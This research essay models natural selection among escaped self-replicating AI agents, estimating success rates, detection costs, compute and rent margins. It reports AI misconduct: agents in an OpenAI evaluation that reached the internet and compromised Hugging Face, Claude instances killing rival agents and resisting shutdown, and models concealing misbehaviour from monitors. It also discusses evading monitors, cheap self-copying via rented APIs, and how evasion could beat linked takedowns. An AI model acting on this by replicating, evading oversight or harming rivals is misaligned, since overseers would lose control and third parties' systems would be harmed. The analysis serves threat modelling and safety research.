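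The hardest stage was starting inference on unfamiliar hardware, though small models did surprisingly well at it. Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware that Zhou and Freeman tried. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a similar weakness on RepliBench, where models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to replicate onto it.

The inherited notes that raised a small model's success rate from 45% to 84% helped with this stage. The notes don't change the drive to replicate, but they make it more valuable. If 45% and 84% were the success probabilities of whole attempts, the running example's net return per attempt would rise from 0.39 to 0.78, and s for the variant with a = 0.6 would double from 0.039 to 0.078 per day.

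But these rates apply to only one stage. Multiplying them by the worm's 80% rate for detecting a weakness and 53% rate for exploiting it suggests that the whole attempt succeeds roughly 19% of the time without notes and 36% with them. These figures are rough because the models differ. Even perfect deployment would raise the success rate only to 42%, because access has become the main constraint.

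Notes could also give a more eager type an indirect advantage. If lineages learn something in each generation, one with two-day generations has five generations of notes after ten days, while one with four-day generations takes twenty days to get there. The faster lineage would have a higher p in the meantime, provided the two don't read each other's notes. Nobody has tested this, and the gain would shrink as both lineages approached the same ceiling.

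### Why only viable descendants count

A type that tries to copy itself faster may also copy itself worse. The best evidence on this tradeoff comes from *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), in which language models evolved in a sealed computer environment. The models had only about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, and none was an agent or had network access.

The models replicated through a text that Hintze calls a genome. The text is a program that builds a new model and trains it on that same text. The trained model then writes the text out from memory, and its errors are the mutations. The environment runs the program and collects the output but does not choose or correct the offspring. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the original genomes, and Hintze checked its work.

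Hintze defines fitness as the mean number of viable offspring, those that can themselves reproduce. Over three generations of one lineage, the models produced 60 offspring, of which 43 were exact copies. The other 17 contained errors, all of them fatal, because changing almost any character of a program breaks it. Counting all 60 would overstate the lineage's reproduction by about 40%.

To see whether selection could improve a replicator, Hintze built a deliberately poor one, in which only 5.5% of offspring were exact copies. A hundred of these models competed, each limited to 40 trillion arithmetic operations per generation. Each model used some of these operations for its own training and a trillion more for each offspring. The ancestor's training took 15.6 trillion, which left enough for 24 offspring.

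The population nearly died out, with only 7 to 12 viable models out of 100 in generations one to three. After 16 generations, however, 92% of offspring were exact copies. All the viable models of the last generation descended from the same two mutations:

| Model | Training cost (trillion operations) | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| After the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
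| After both mutations | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation made replication use more resources and reduced the number of offspring. It spread anyway because six times as many of the offspring were exact copies. If selection had acted on the total number of copies, exact or not, it would have removed the mutation.

In an earlier experiment with the same ancestor, Hintze selected for copying speed alone. A model's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to its speed, measured as one divided by its training cost. Eventually a mutant appeared that had destroyed the settings controlling its training. It hardly trained at all, so it was extremely fast, but it could not produce offspring that replicated. In generation 17 it was chosen as the parent in 99 of the 100 draws, and in generation 18 the population was extinct.

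Selecting for speed did no such damage when the score also counted viability. In another lineage, Hintze scored each model by squaring its share of viable offspring and dividing by the number of operations needed to make a copy. That number fell from 60 trillion to 2.6 billion, a reduction of more than 20,000-fold, and the lineage kept replicating.

The extinction depended on the experimenter's rule of drawing parents by speed. No such rule applies in an outbreak, and a type whose copies cannot copy themselves would leave no descendants. Sterile copies could still occupy machines that working copies might have used, as they took up places in Hintze's populations. An estimate of s based on counting installations would also be misleading, because the count would include sterile copies.

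Take a variant in the running example that makes one attempt per day, twice the resident's rate, but rushes the last stage. As before, 40% of its attempts produce a running copy, but only 30% of those copies receive the task in a form that lets them continue, so its success probability is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The variant starts 0.4 running copies per agent per day, of which 0.12 per agent per day can replicate in turn. The resident starts only 0.2, but all of them can replicate. After losses, the variant grows at 0.04 per day and the resident at 0.15, so s is −0.11. A count of new installations would wrongly suggest that the variant spreads twice as fast as the resident.

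Two other experiments tested whether models could inherit weights directly, which is closer to how an escaped agent would copy itself, and whether they could pass on knowledge by teaching. In the first, each model's weights encoded a program that copied those weights with small random changes. Hintze selected for performance on a simple task and ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. Accuracy started at 50% and stalled at 57 to 60%. At the highest rate, most populations died out because errors accumulated faster than selection could remove them. Another 12 populations at that rate independently evolved to copy themselves without mutations. A model that does this leaves no broken offspring, which is an advantage even though its lineage stops adapting. When Hintze gave exact copies a fitness of zero, all 80 populations died out. Escaped agents that copy their weights exactly would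 have the same advantage, and only the text and fine-tuning passed on with the weights could vary.

Replication by teaching has the same bottleneck. Hintze had the pre-trained model Qwen3-0.6B generate text and train a child on it. Sampling and training on 2 billion tokens took about two days on a data-centre GPU or three on a consumer graphics card. The child could reproduce the genome, but on benchmarks it recovered only about a third of its parent's lead over random guessing. An agent that replicated this way would spend almost all of each cycle on training, so a stronger drive to replicate would hardly produce more copies, and rushing the training would produce worse ones.

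The speed experiment followed a single population, so the collapse in generation 18 shows that a collapse can happen but not how often. Most of the genome was fragile program code, whereas an agent's notes are ordinary text that can contain mistakes and still be useful, so fatal errors may be rarer among agents. However common these errors are, it still makes sense to count viable descendants, because a copy that cannot copy itself adds nothing to the next generation.

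### Plausible values

For a model copying its own weights onto weak, undefended machines, the experiments support a success probability of about 0.06 (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on its third machine) to 0.4 (the worm). Higher rates came from easier tasks or from models that installed something other than themselves, except in an early Fudan University study, where two models replicated on instruction in 50% and 90% of ten trials (Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* describes the controlled set-up).

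Outside these tests, where most machines are not deliberately vulnerable, a rate of 0.01 to 0.1 seems more plausible for the open-weight models tested. This estimate is a judgement based mainly on how rare usable weaknesses are. A model as skilled as Opus 4.6 that could copy its own weights might reach 0.8 on weak targets, and the whole range would be higher for it. These rates don't account for refusals or defenders' efforts.

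The effect of extra drive on the attempt rate depends on the share of the cycle that an agent spends waiting. That share is about 98% with Palisade Research's times and a two-day cycle. It could be below 20% on slow household devices, and it is zero for an agent that already works without pause.

Plausible values of p in the open fall on both sides of 0.06, the break-even value in the running example. For a variant that halves its wait, if p is between 0.01 and 0.4, s is between −0.024 and +0.163 per day when attempts take an hour, and between −0.002 and +0.015 per day when they take 40 hours.

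## What extra attempts cost in detection and takedown

In the running example, extra attempts stopped giving a net benefit when the success probability fell to 0.06, because the assumed exposure per attempt, q, was also 0.06. No published experiment gives a value for q. The test networks behind the figures for p had no active defences, so attempts there triggered no takedowns, and q has to be estimated from less direct evidence.

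The cost of an attempt also depends on why copies disappear and whose copies they are.

| Source of removal | What sets it off | Effect on s |
|---|---|---|
| Background loss ($d_0$) | Expired accounts, unpaid bills, machines that owners switch off | Cancels if both types lose copies at the same rate |
| Exposure per attempt (q) | One particular copying attempt | Enters, because a type that tries more often triggers more takedowns |
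| Alarm at total numbers | The size or combined activity of the whole population | Cancels while both types share the alarm and the response |
| Linked takedown (K) | A triggered takedown that reaches relatives through shared accounts, machines or software | Enters, but only through copies of the same type |

An alarm triggered by the total number of rogue agents need not select against a variant that copies itself more eagerly, even though the variant triggers it sooner. Suppose that defenders ignore rogue agents until there are 1,000 of them, and then remove them at an extra rate of 0.5 per existing copy per day. If the resident and the variant share the same machines, the alarm comes sooner for both, and s is +0.034 per day before and after it.

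The outcome changes if the two types are on separate networks, each with its own alarm. Suppose each starts with 10 copies. The variant grows at 0.184 per day and sets off its alarm on day 25, when it reaches 1,000 copies and outnumbers the resident by more than two to one. It then shrinks at 0.316 per day, to about 170 copies by day 31, when the resident reaches 1,000. Over those six days s is −0.47 per day. Once both alarms have gone off, s returns to +0.034 per day.

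### How visible an attempt is

Moving the model weights is probably the most conspicuous stage of copying. The 100 GB transfer that worried Jamieson O'Reilly carries as much data as about 250 million copies of Slammer, a worm that spread across the internet in 2003 and fitted into a single 404-byte packet.

At the success rates of the worm built by Guan and colleagues, about 42% of attempts reach the transfer. Each resident agent in the running example would then send about 21 GB per day, and each variant agent about 25 GB. The traffic rises in proportion to attempts, so any risk it carries affects s. A smaller model would be less visible, since an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 8 GB at one byte per parameter. But models of that size struggled to complete the replication sequence, so an agent that lowers its q this way may also lower its p.

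How much risk the traffic carries depends on who is watching. The best evidence on close watching comes from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored those models. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

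METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This suggests that exposure is fairly low while a deployment is small and nobody is looking for it, and that K is close to the size of the whole deployment once somebody is.

David Rein of METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a rogue model. He fooled or disabled the existing monitors with modest effort, though METR thinks monitors with access to his notes would have caught him almost immediately. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Rein estimated that the company would catch a rogue model within a few days, or at most weeks, because achieving anything meaningful takes many actions. Anthropic's best internal models performed close to chance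 when METR had them distinguish 16 effective strategies for getting past the monitoring from 16 ineffective ones.

Rein's estimate gives a rough upper bound on q. If each copy makes an attempt every two days and defenders catch it after two weeks on average, the detection rate is about 0.07 per copy per day. This means q is at most 0.14, and it is that high only if copying attempts cause every detection. If defenders catch a copy after three days on average, the bound rises to 0.67. At that value, an extra attempt would lead to the loss of more copies than the 0.4 it yields, even if each takedown removed only the agent responsible.

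These bounds apply inside an AI company, which owns the machines, keeps records of what runs on them and can switch everything off. An agent on a neglected computer elsewhere might face a far lower q. The bounds may also soon be out of date, because METR assessed the models between 16 February and 16 March 2026 and expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR also let companies redact private information and withdraw without announcement, although it stands by its conclusions.

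### Detection delay at OpenAI and Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is a better documented case of slow detection. The agents were not replicating, so it gives no value for q, but it shows how long a takedown can lag behind the activity that prompts it. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, except for 16 July, when Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

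| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags activity on OpenAI's research network; responders trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation and let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage caused by heavy agent activity; OpenAI takes the affected server offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
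| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious internal activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects it to Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' involvement |

OpenAI detected the activity 11 days after the agents reached the internet and 22 days after the first alert. The monitoring tool had worked in June, but the people responding to it did not think they needed to stop the evaluation. An alert does not always lead to a takedown, so q depends on the chance of both.

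Hugging Face reacted faster. According to its technical timeline, the agents were inside its infrastructure for about two and a half days, with recovered actions running from 9 to 13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the last recovered action marks the end, detection came around 11 July. That fits poorly with Hugging Face's notice of Thursday 16 July, which said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". On either account, the delay was a matter of days.

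The alert of 5 July resembles an alarm triggered by the total number of agents, because their combined activity had brought the server down. The response resembled a linked takedown, because the agents had been using the same credentials and OpenAI could cut off many of them at once. Three days later, however, agents reached the internet by another route. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July.

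For agents that do copy themselves, a delay before takedown postpones the losses from extra attempts and makes them larger. Without takedowns, the running example's resident grows at 0.18 per day and the variant at 0.22. Over 11 days, one resident agent becomes about 7 and one variant agent about 11. If defenders then trace and remove the whole family, the variant loses more copies than the resident does. An observer who measured s during the delay would get +0.04 per day and see no sign of the coming losses.

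### Slammer and Conficker

Two computer worms seem to offer a natural experiment on conspicuous and inconspicuous copying. One of them, Slammer, began to spread on 25 January 2003 by attacking a weakness in Microsoft's database software. Moore and colleagues found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes (*Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003). It infected at least 75,000 machines. Its traffic overloaded networks, which slowed its growth and made it obvious. Network operators began to block its packets within hours.

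Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, forming a botnet, a group of machines that its operators could command together. Defenders took over the internet addresses that the operators needed to send commands, and the operators abandoned the botnet. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found that nearly a million machines still carried Conficker six years later.

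Slammer and Conficker differed in too many ways to conclude that Slammer disappeared sooner because it copied itself more aggressively. Slammer lived only in a machine's memory, so a restart removed it, whereas Conficker saved itself to disk. Slammer infected servers whose administrators noticed the outage, while many of Conficker's victims were ordinary computers that nobody maintained. Most networks could easily block Slammer's packets. Conficker became less of a priority after its operators had gone, and some internet providers may have judged it too harmless to clean up. Conficker also spread quickly, reaching millions of machines within months.

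The pair therefore can't be used to estimate s, because that would require two types that differ in attempt rate and face the same defenders on the same machines. Conficker is more useful as evidence on removal from neglected machines. If infections fell from about 6 million to 1 million in six years, the net loss was about 0.0008 per copy per day, about 25 times lower than the running example's $d_0$. The true removal rate must have been somewhat higher, because infected machines kept infecting others. A background rate that low would let a type with almost no drive to replicate persist for years.

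### Averaging rare, large takedowns

So far we have assumed that a steady number of copies is lost each day. Defenders may instead act rarely and remove many copies at once, and then it matters whether we take logarithms before or after averaging. Copying multiplies the population, and a sweep multiplies it by the fraction that survives, so their average daily effect on growth is the average of the logarithms of the daily multipliers.

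Suppose that once a month defenders run a sweep that looks for traces of copying. It removes 90% of the high-drive type, the running example's variant, and 50% of the low-drive type, its resident. Surviving fractions of 0.1 and 0.5 change s to

$$s = 0.034 + \frac{\ln 0.1 - \ln 0.5}{30} = 0.034 - 0.054 = -0.020 \text{ per day}$$

Each sweep removes 90% of the high-drive type and 50% of the low-drive type, so the high-drive type's survival rate is a fifth of the low-drive type's. With sweeps every 30 days, this makes s negative. Spreading the 40-percentage-point difference in removals over 30 days would give the wrong sign, because it comes to only 0.013 per day and would leave s at +0.021. Both types still grow, the low-drive type at 0.127 per day and the high-drive type at 0.107. With sweeps every 47 days, s would be about zero.

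When sweeps come at random, the average number of copies can also mislead. Suppose each month carries a one-in-six chance of a sweep that removes 99.9% of the variant and none of the resident. Averaged over all possible years, the ratio of variants to residents rises about 23,000-fold in a year. Nearly all of that average comes from the 11% of years with no sweep, in which the ratio rises about 200,000-fold. A year with two sweeps, the expected number, leaves the ratio at about a fifth of its starting value, and in 62% of years the ratio falls. On the log scale, s is −0.004 per day, which describes what happens to a lineage over many months. The average number of copies does not, because it is taken over many possible histories and a lineage goes through only one.

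If a sweep removes every copy, the logarithm of the surviving fraction is minus infinity, and no growth rate between sweeps can make up for it. Linked losses therefore deserve a lot of weight, since copies that share one account, or one software flaw that defenders can use to find them, may all disappear in the same hour.

### Lo and Zhao's model of common failures

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, apply the same averaging to a different trait, the share of its activity that an AI lineage devotes to helping humans. Their unit is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference model. Instances in a lineage share a heritable policy, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year. In each generation, an instance either puts all its resources into replication (the self-directed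 action) or gives up a fraction c of them to provide a service to humans (the aligned action). The heritable trait is f, the probability of the aligned action.

Each generation also has a chance u of a shock that strikes all instances at once, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, a loss of energy supply or a coordinated shutdown. After a shock, the lineage continues only through restoration. Its own capacity to restore itself is $h_A$ and the humans' capacity to restore it is $h_H$, both in instances per existing instance. Humans restore an aligned instance with probability v and a self-directed one with probability 1 − v, so v measures how accurately they tell the two apart. If an instance that keeps all its resources yields m instances in a normal generation, the long-run log growth per generation is

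$$I(f) = u \ln\left[h_A + (1-v)h_H + f(2v-1)h_H\right] + (1-u)\ln\left[m(1-fc)\right]$$

In normal generations alignment is pure cost. In a shock it pays, because humans bring back more of the aligned instances. A wholly self-directed lineage that cannot restore itself, and that faces humans who never make a mistake, dies out at the first shock. Some alignment is therefore worth its price as insurance, even though no instance intends it that way. The share that maximises growth is

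$$f^* = \frac{u}{c} - \frac{1-u}{2v-1}\left[(1-v) + \frac{h_A}{h_H}\right]$$

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. If shocks come in 2% of generations and alignment costs 10% of resources, the best share is 20% when humans target perfectly and the lineage cannot restore itself. The bracket holds the two things that erode it. With the same shock rate and cost, the best share falls to zero if humans are right 85.5% of the time or less. It also falls to zero under perfect targeting once the lineage's own restoration capacity reaches about 20% of the humans' capacity.

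Selection can push a lineage across these thresholds. If a lineage can invest in restoring itself, and this protects it more per unit of resources than alignment does, selection abruptly replaces alignment with self-reliance. Growth can have the same effect without any such investment, because a fixed human capacity has to cover more instances. Humans who do the work of careful targeting may also lose out to humans who benefit without contributing. Rewards in normal times work better, and if they make up for the resources spent on alignment, selection favours full alignment. But a positive share may still be too small to keep the human population from shrinking.

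Rogue agents are at the unfavourable end of this model because defenders won't restore an escaped lineage they have just removed. That makes $h_H$ zero, so alignment gives no protection and selection removes it. The insurance principle still applies. In the monthly sweep, the low-drive type gives up 0.034 per day of growth between sweeps but avoids losses of 0.054.

The model's assumptions limit the analogy. The chance of a shock is the same whatever the lineages do, so a shock resembles background removal more than exposure caused by copying, and lineages differ only in how well they recover. That chance is also constant over time, whereas real defenders would change whom they target. Lineages are large enough that luck averages out, and instances of one type choose their actions independently. Mixing the two actions would bring no benefit if all instances of a type acted together, as copies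 running identical weights and instructions might well do. Lo and Zhao describe the thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the parameters are hard to estimate. Selection in the model is also slow. In simulations of three cases, the median time to come close to the best share was 600 to 2,200 generations, which is at least 150 years even with three-month generations.

### When heavier penalties favour evasion

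A second part of the model is more relevant to takedowns. Humans still control deployment, and there are no shocks or rewards. When humans judge an instance to be self-directed, they reduce its number of offspring by a fraction π, the penalty. They misjudge an instance with probability ε. Four heritable types compete. The self-directed type does not change its behavior, and the compliant type provides the service at a cost c. The display type remains self-directed but incurs a cost to look aligned, while the escape type incurs a cost to replicate outside the channels that humans control.

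In Lo and Zhao's example, c and ε are both 0.10, the display cost is 0.15 and the escape cost is 0.20. The table gives each type's growth factor as a percentage of what an unpenalised self-directed type would achieve. In each column, selection favours the type with the highest figure.

| Type | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 91% | 73% | 19% |
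| Compliant | 89% | 87% | 82% |
| Display | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Escape | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Compliance wins only for penalties between about 0.12 and 0.56. Below that range, being self-directed is worth the punishment. Above it, compliant instances lose more from providing the service and being punished by mistake than they would from using a disguise. The upper limit exists because humans sometimes punish compliant instances by mistake. Without those errors, no penalty would be too strong, as long as instances lost more from display and escape than from compliance.

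The result depends on the assumption that display and escape avoid the penalty completely, which favours the evaders. There is some evidence for the general tendency. Lo and Zhao cite work by Baker and colleagues in which strong training pressure against misbehaviour visible in a model's reasoning led models to conceal the misbehaviour. The pressure there came from training individual models, not from selection in a population of copies.

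The accounting equation gives a similar result for escaped agents, even when defenders make no errors. In an invented example, an evasive variant makes as many attempts as the resident, but its precautions lower its success probability from 0.4 to 0.3 and its exposure per attempt from 0.06 to 0.02. If each takedown removes one copy, the evasive variant grows more slowly, at 0.12 per day against the resident's 0.15. It grows faster than the resident once K, the number of copies removed per takedown, passes 2.5. At K = 10 the resident shrinks at 0.12 per day while the evasive variant grows at 0.03, so the variant's s is +0.15.

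For agents that take no precautions, an extra replication attempt loses copies once K exceeds 6.7, but for the evasive variant extra attempts gain copies until K reaches 15. Between those values, heavier linked takedowns therefore select against a stronger drive to replicate only among agents that take no precautions.

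## What copying costs in compute and what it captures

Precautions against takedown use compute, and so does every attempt to copy. The running example has assumed ample compute (g = 1), so the only drawback of extra attempts is the risk of being caught. An escaped agent would rarely have that much compute. While it looks for a host or gets a new copy running, it isn't earning money or keeping hold of the machines it already has. Its copies need money or machines to run, so an agent that only copied itself would soon have nowhere to put them.

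### A compute budget

Let f be the share of its compute that an agent spends on copying. The rest, 1 − f, goes on getting and keeping resources. A simple formula in which copying needs both is

$$b = B\,f^{\alpha}(1-f)^{1-\alpha}$$

where b is the number of new copies per agent per day, B depends on how much compute the agent has and how well it uses it, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The copying rate is zero at f = 0, when the agent never tries, and at f = 1, when it has no resources for a new copy.

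Taking logarithms and setting the slope to zero gives

$$\frac{\alpha}{f} - \frac{1-\alpha}{1-f} = 0$$

which holds when f = α. The best share to spend on copying is therefore α itself. Below it, more copying effort produces more copies, and above it, fewer.

The table assumes α = 0.3. The variant puts 20% more compute into copying than the resident and makes 20% more attempts. In every row, the resident makes 0.2 copies per day and grows at 0.15 per day, as in the running example with K = 1. The variant loses another 0.006 copies per day to takedowns because of its extra attempts.

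| Resident's share on copying (f) | Change in copies from 20% more effort | s per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +4.8% | +0.004 |
| 0.1 | +4.0% | +0.002 |
| 0.2 | +1.9% | −0.002 |
| 0.3 | −0.8% | −0.008 |
| 0.5 | −9.7% | −0.025 |

With ample compute, s was +0.034. Here even the positive values are about a tenth of that, and s turns negative at an f of about 0.15, well below the share that produces the most copies. At f = 0.2 the variant makes 2% more copies than the resident but triggers 20% more takedowns, which more than cancels the gain. The resident population grows in every row, yet growth by copying does not always favour more copying in this case. The rule that it does holds only when g is constant, and g falls as the variant diverts compute from the work that pays for its copies.

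The size of these effects depends on how far one use of compute can replace the other. The formula lets an agent make up for poor resources with more copying effort, at a declining rate. If instead every new copy takes fixed amounts of copying work and resource work, in the ratio 3 to 7, the best share is still 0.3. But at f = 0.2 the agent has resources to spare, so 20% more copying effort yields 20% more copies and s is back at +0.034. At f = 0.5 resources are the limit, so the same change yields 20% fewer copies and s is −0.046. In both versions extra effort stops producing more copies at the same share, but the gain it produces below that share differs by a factor of ten.

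A real agent's α would depend mostly on how it gets its hosts. An agent that breaks into machines uses electricity and hardware that somebody else paid for, so it needs little compute for acquiring resources and α is high. With α = 0.9, an agent using half its compute on copying would get 15% more copies from 20% more copying effort, and s would be +0.024. An agent that rents its servers has to earn the rent, which lowers α. Slow hardware makes the conflict between copying and earning severe. A 40-hour copying attempt on household devices would leave no compute for earning during that time.

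The formula also omits the money and attention that go to keeping existing copies running rather than making new ones. An agent that neglects its accounts to make more copies will lose more of the copies it has. If this neglect raised the background removal rate of the variant at f = 0.2 from 0.02 to 0.03 per day, its s would fall from −0.002 to −0.012. Background removal would not cancel out of s here, because the two types divide their compute differently.

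### Earning the rent

The margins could be thin. Suppose, using invented prices, that a copy on a rented server costs $20 a day to run and would earn $30 a day if it worked full time. It has to pay another $20 to start a new copy.

The resident spends a fifth of its compute on copying and earns $24 with the rest. After paying for itself it has $4 left, enough for one new copy every five days. That is 0.2 copies per day, which matches what its attempts yield in the running example, so money doesn't limit its copying. The variant spends 24% on copying, earns $22.80 and has $2.80 left. Its attempts could produce 0.24 copies per day, but it can only afford 0.14, so g falls to 0.58. After losses it grows at 0.084 per day, compared with the resident's 0.15, so s is −0.066. An agent that spent more than a third of its compute on copying couldn't pay its own rent.

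A small change in prices can reverse the direction of selection. If a full day's work brought in $32.63 instead of $30, the variant could pay for all its extra copies and s would be +0.034. An 8% fall in the price of servers would do the same. Either change affects the resident and the variant alike, but it doesn't cancel out of s because the resident already had just enough money for its attempts and the variant did not.

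METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication estimated how much money and computing power rogue agents could obtain and considered whether anyone could shut them down. METR later gave the threat lower priority. Total revenue and compute affect how large a rogue population could become, but the sign of s depends on the margin that a single copy makes over its own running costs. Selection may be strong in a population too small to do much harm, or very weak in a large, rich one. Estimating the margin would also require current prices, since a difference of 8 or 9% is decisive in the example above.

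### Carrying weights or renting a model

An agent does not need its own model. Many ordinary agents consist of text files, which hold their instructions, notes and memories, and freely available software that sends requests to a company's model through an API (a paid connection to a model running on the company's servers). If such an agent put its files on another server and started the same software there, the copy would be about as capable as the original, without any weights being moved. Some people who write about AI risk call agents that copy themselves this way personality self-replicators.

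Copying is far easier for personality self-replicators than for agents with their own weights. If its files came to 1 MB, a personality self-replicator would send a hundred-thousandth of the 100 GB that a large model's weights can take up. It would avoid both the conspicuous transfer of weights and the difficult work of starting inference on unfamiliar hardware. It should therefore have a shorter T, a higher p and perhaps a lower q. It could also run on a far stronger model than any whose weights it could copy.

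Running a copy costs money because the provider charges for every token. An agent on a captured machine can run all day at the owner's expense, while a personality self-replicator has to earn its fees or use an account that somebody else pays for. If $20 a day in the dollar example now goes to model access, but a new copy costs only $2 to start, the variant's $2.80 is enough for 1.4 new copies a day, many more than its attempts can produce. Its s is +0.034, compared with −0.066 for the same agent with a $20 starting cost. A low starting cost favours a stronger drive to replicate as long as each copy can cover its own fees. If the copies can't, they stop within days and the lineage has only spent money faster.

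| | Agent with its own weights | Personality self-replicator |
|---|---|---|
| What moves to the new host | Gigabytes of weights, plus prompt and notes | Text files |
| Cost of starting a copy | High on rented servers, low on captured ones | Low |
| Cost of running a copy | Rent, or nothing on a captured machine | A fee for every token |
| Who can cut it off | The owner or host of each machine | The model's provider, for every copy on an account at once; also the host of each machine |

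The last row matters most for selection. A provider that closes an account removes every copy using it, so K is the number of copies that share the account. If the provider detects the account through copying attempts, s would be −0.02 with ten copies on one account, as in the running example with K = 10, however little compute copying took.

How quickly a provider cuts off access depends on when it finds out about the problem. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of that document, describes a case from April in which human contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The key gave them access to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The case provides little evidence about q, since nobody was copying anything,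 but it suggests that almost all of the delay would come from the time taken to discover the problem.

Free compute seems hard to get on a large scale. According to rud.is, Anthropic argues that a working method for taking over other people's agents would already be valuable as a source of free compute, and that no significant operation of that kind is known to have succeeded. This is evidence against assuming that personality self-replicators could run on stolen access for long, but it is weak because a successful operation would try to stay hidden.

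A provider can also change what its customers' agents can do without closing any accounts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products with identical weights, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 is much better than the older Opus 4.8 at developing exploits. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because filters detect those requests and pass them to the older model. Anthropic's filters would partly determine the success probability of a lineage renting Fable 5, and that probability could change overnight for every copy. The attempt rate could also change overnight if the provider switched to a model less inclined to follow the inherited instructions. An agent with its own weights keeps both traits until it changes them itself.

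Strict providers might therefore select for agents that don't need them. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as other ways of extracting a model's abilities become more expensive. That prediction concerns human thieves, but the logic resembles that of Lo and Zhao's escape type, which accepts a penalty to get outside the channels humans control. Cutting off rented access removes personality self-replicators and leaves machines and money for the remaining lineages. For now, those lineages would have to run on small models, which replicate less reliably.

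### Taking resources from rival agents

An agent can also gain resources by taking them from other agents, which becomes more important once suitable hosts run short. Suppose an aggressive type picks other copies at random, at a rate of δ per day for each of its own copies. When it finds a copy of the resident type, it shuts that copy down and installs a copy of itself in its place. If the aggressive type makes up a share v of the population, each of its copies gains δ(1 − v) per day and each resident loses δv. The difference is

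$$s = \delta(1-v) + \delta v = \delta$$

whatever the share. With δ = 0.05, s is +0.05 per day, and the total number of agents doesn't change at all.

Shutting a rival down without taking over its machine gives an aggressive type a much smaller advantage, because it gains nothing directly. In that case, s is δv minus the growth lost to fighting. If compute use and retaliation lower its growth rate by 0.01 per day, an aggressive type with δ = 0.05 declines whenever it makes up less than 20% of the population, so it could hardly spread from a single mutant. The exception is a rival on the same machine. If two copies share a GPU that supports one attempt a day in total, the survivor of a fight goes from 0.5 attempts a day to 1, which raises its growth rate by 0.17 per day at the running example's net return.

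Agents have removed one another in experiments. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026), researchers put three instances of the same Claude model on one server. Each had orders to move the same software to a different programming language, and none knew at first about the others. Over four hours, the instances of every model tested tended to assume that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of accounts and ran programs that repeatedly killed their rivals' processes.

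Anthropic ran this 120 times per model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which all the agents agreed to stop. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent shutting out the others or did not settle. The newer models used more force than the truce figure suggests, because in some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview one agent locked out its rivals, then later reversed this and made peace.

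A similar conflict arose by accident. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 agents solving mathematics problems sometimes started in the same working directory, where they shared files and a request limit. Many of them killed the agents they shared with and tried to avoid being killed. This was the only instance Anthropic had observed. In its general audit of about 2,900 investigations per model, Mythos 5 scored very low on unprompted self-preservation, about the same as other recent Claude models. The behaviour seems to depend on another agent being an obstacle, so an audit that rarely creates that situation would rarely find it.

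These results don't show natural selection among the agents, because no agent in the turf war left any descendants. Anthropic describes some of the sabotage programs as self-replicating, but those were the agents' tools, not copies of the agents. A winning agent got control of a server that it could use to finish its task. To estimate δ, we would need to know how often a winner installs a working copy of itself on a server it has taken, and neither case provides that rate.

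The agents in each run were also copies of one model. If the trait under study is in the weights, every agent killed carried the same version of the trait as its killer, so the killing reduced that version's own numbers. A lineage whose members attacked each other would do worse than one whose members recognised their relatives. Selection could favour the killing only if the trait was in the instructions, which differed between the three agents.

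The experiment does establish that models differ in how they end such conflicts, which is the kind of inherited difference selection would need. But no run mixed two models, so nobody knows whether a type that makes truces could compete with one that doesn't. Several Mythos 5 runs suggest a way it might lose. The agents agreed to a contest between their programs, and the losers gave up the codebase and with it their original orders. An agent that keeps such an agreement with a rival that would have broken it gives up its resources and gets nothing in return.

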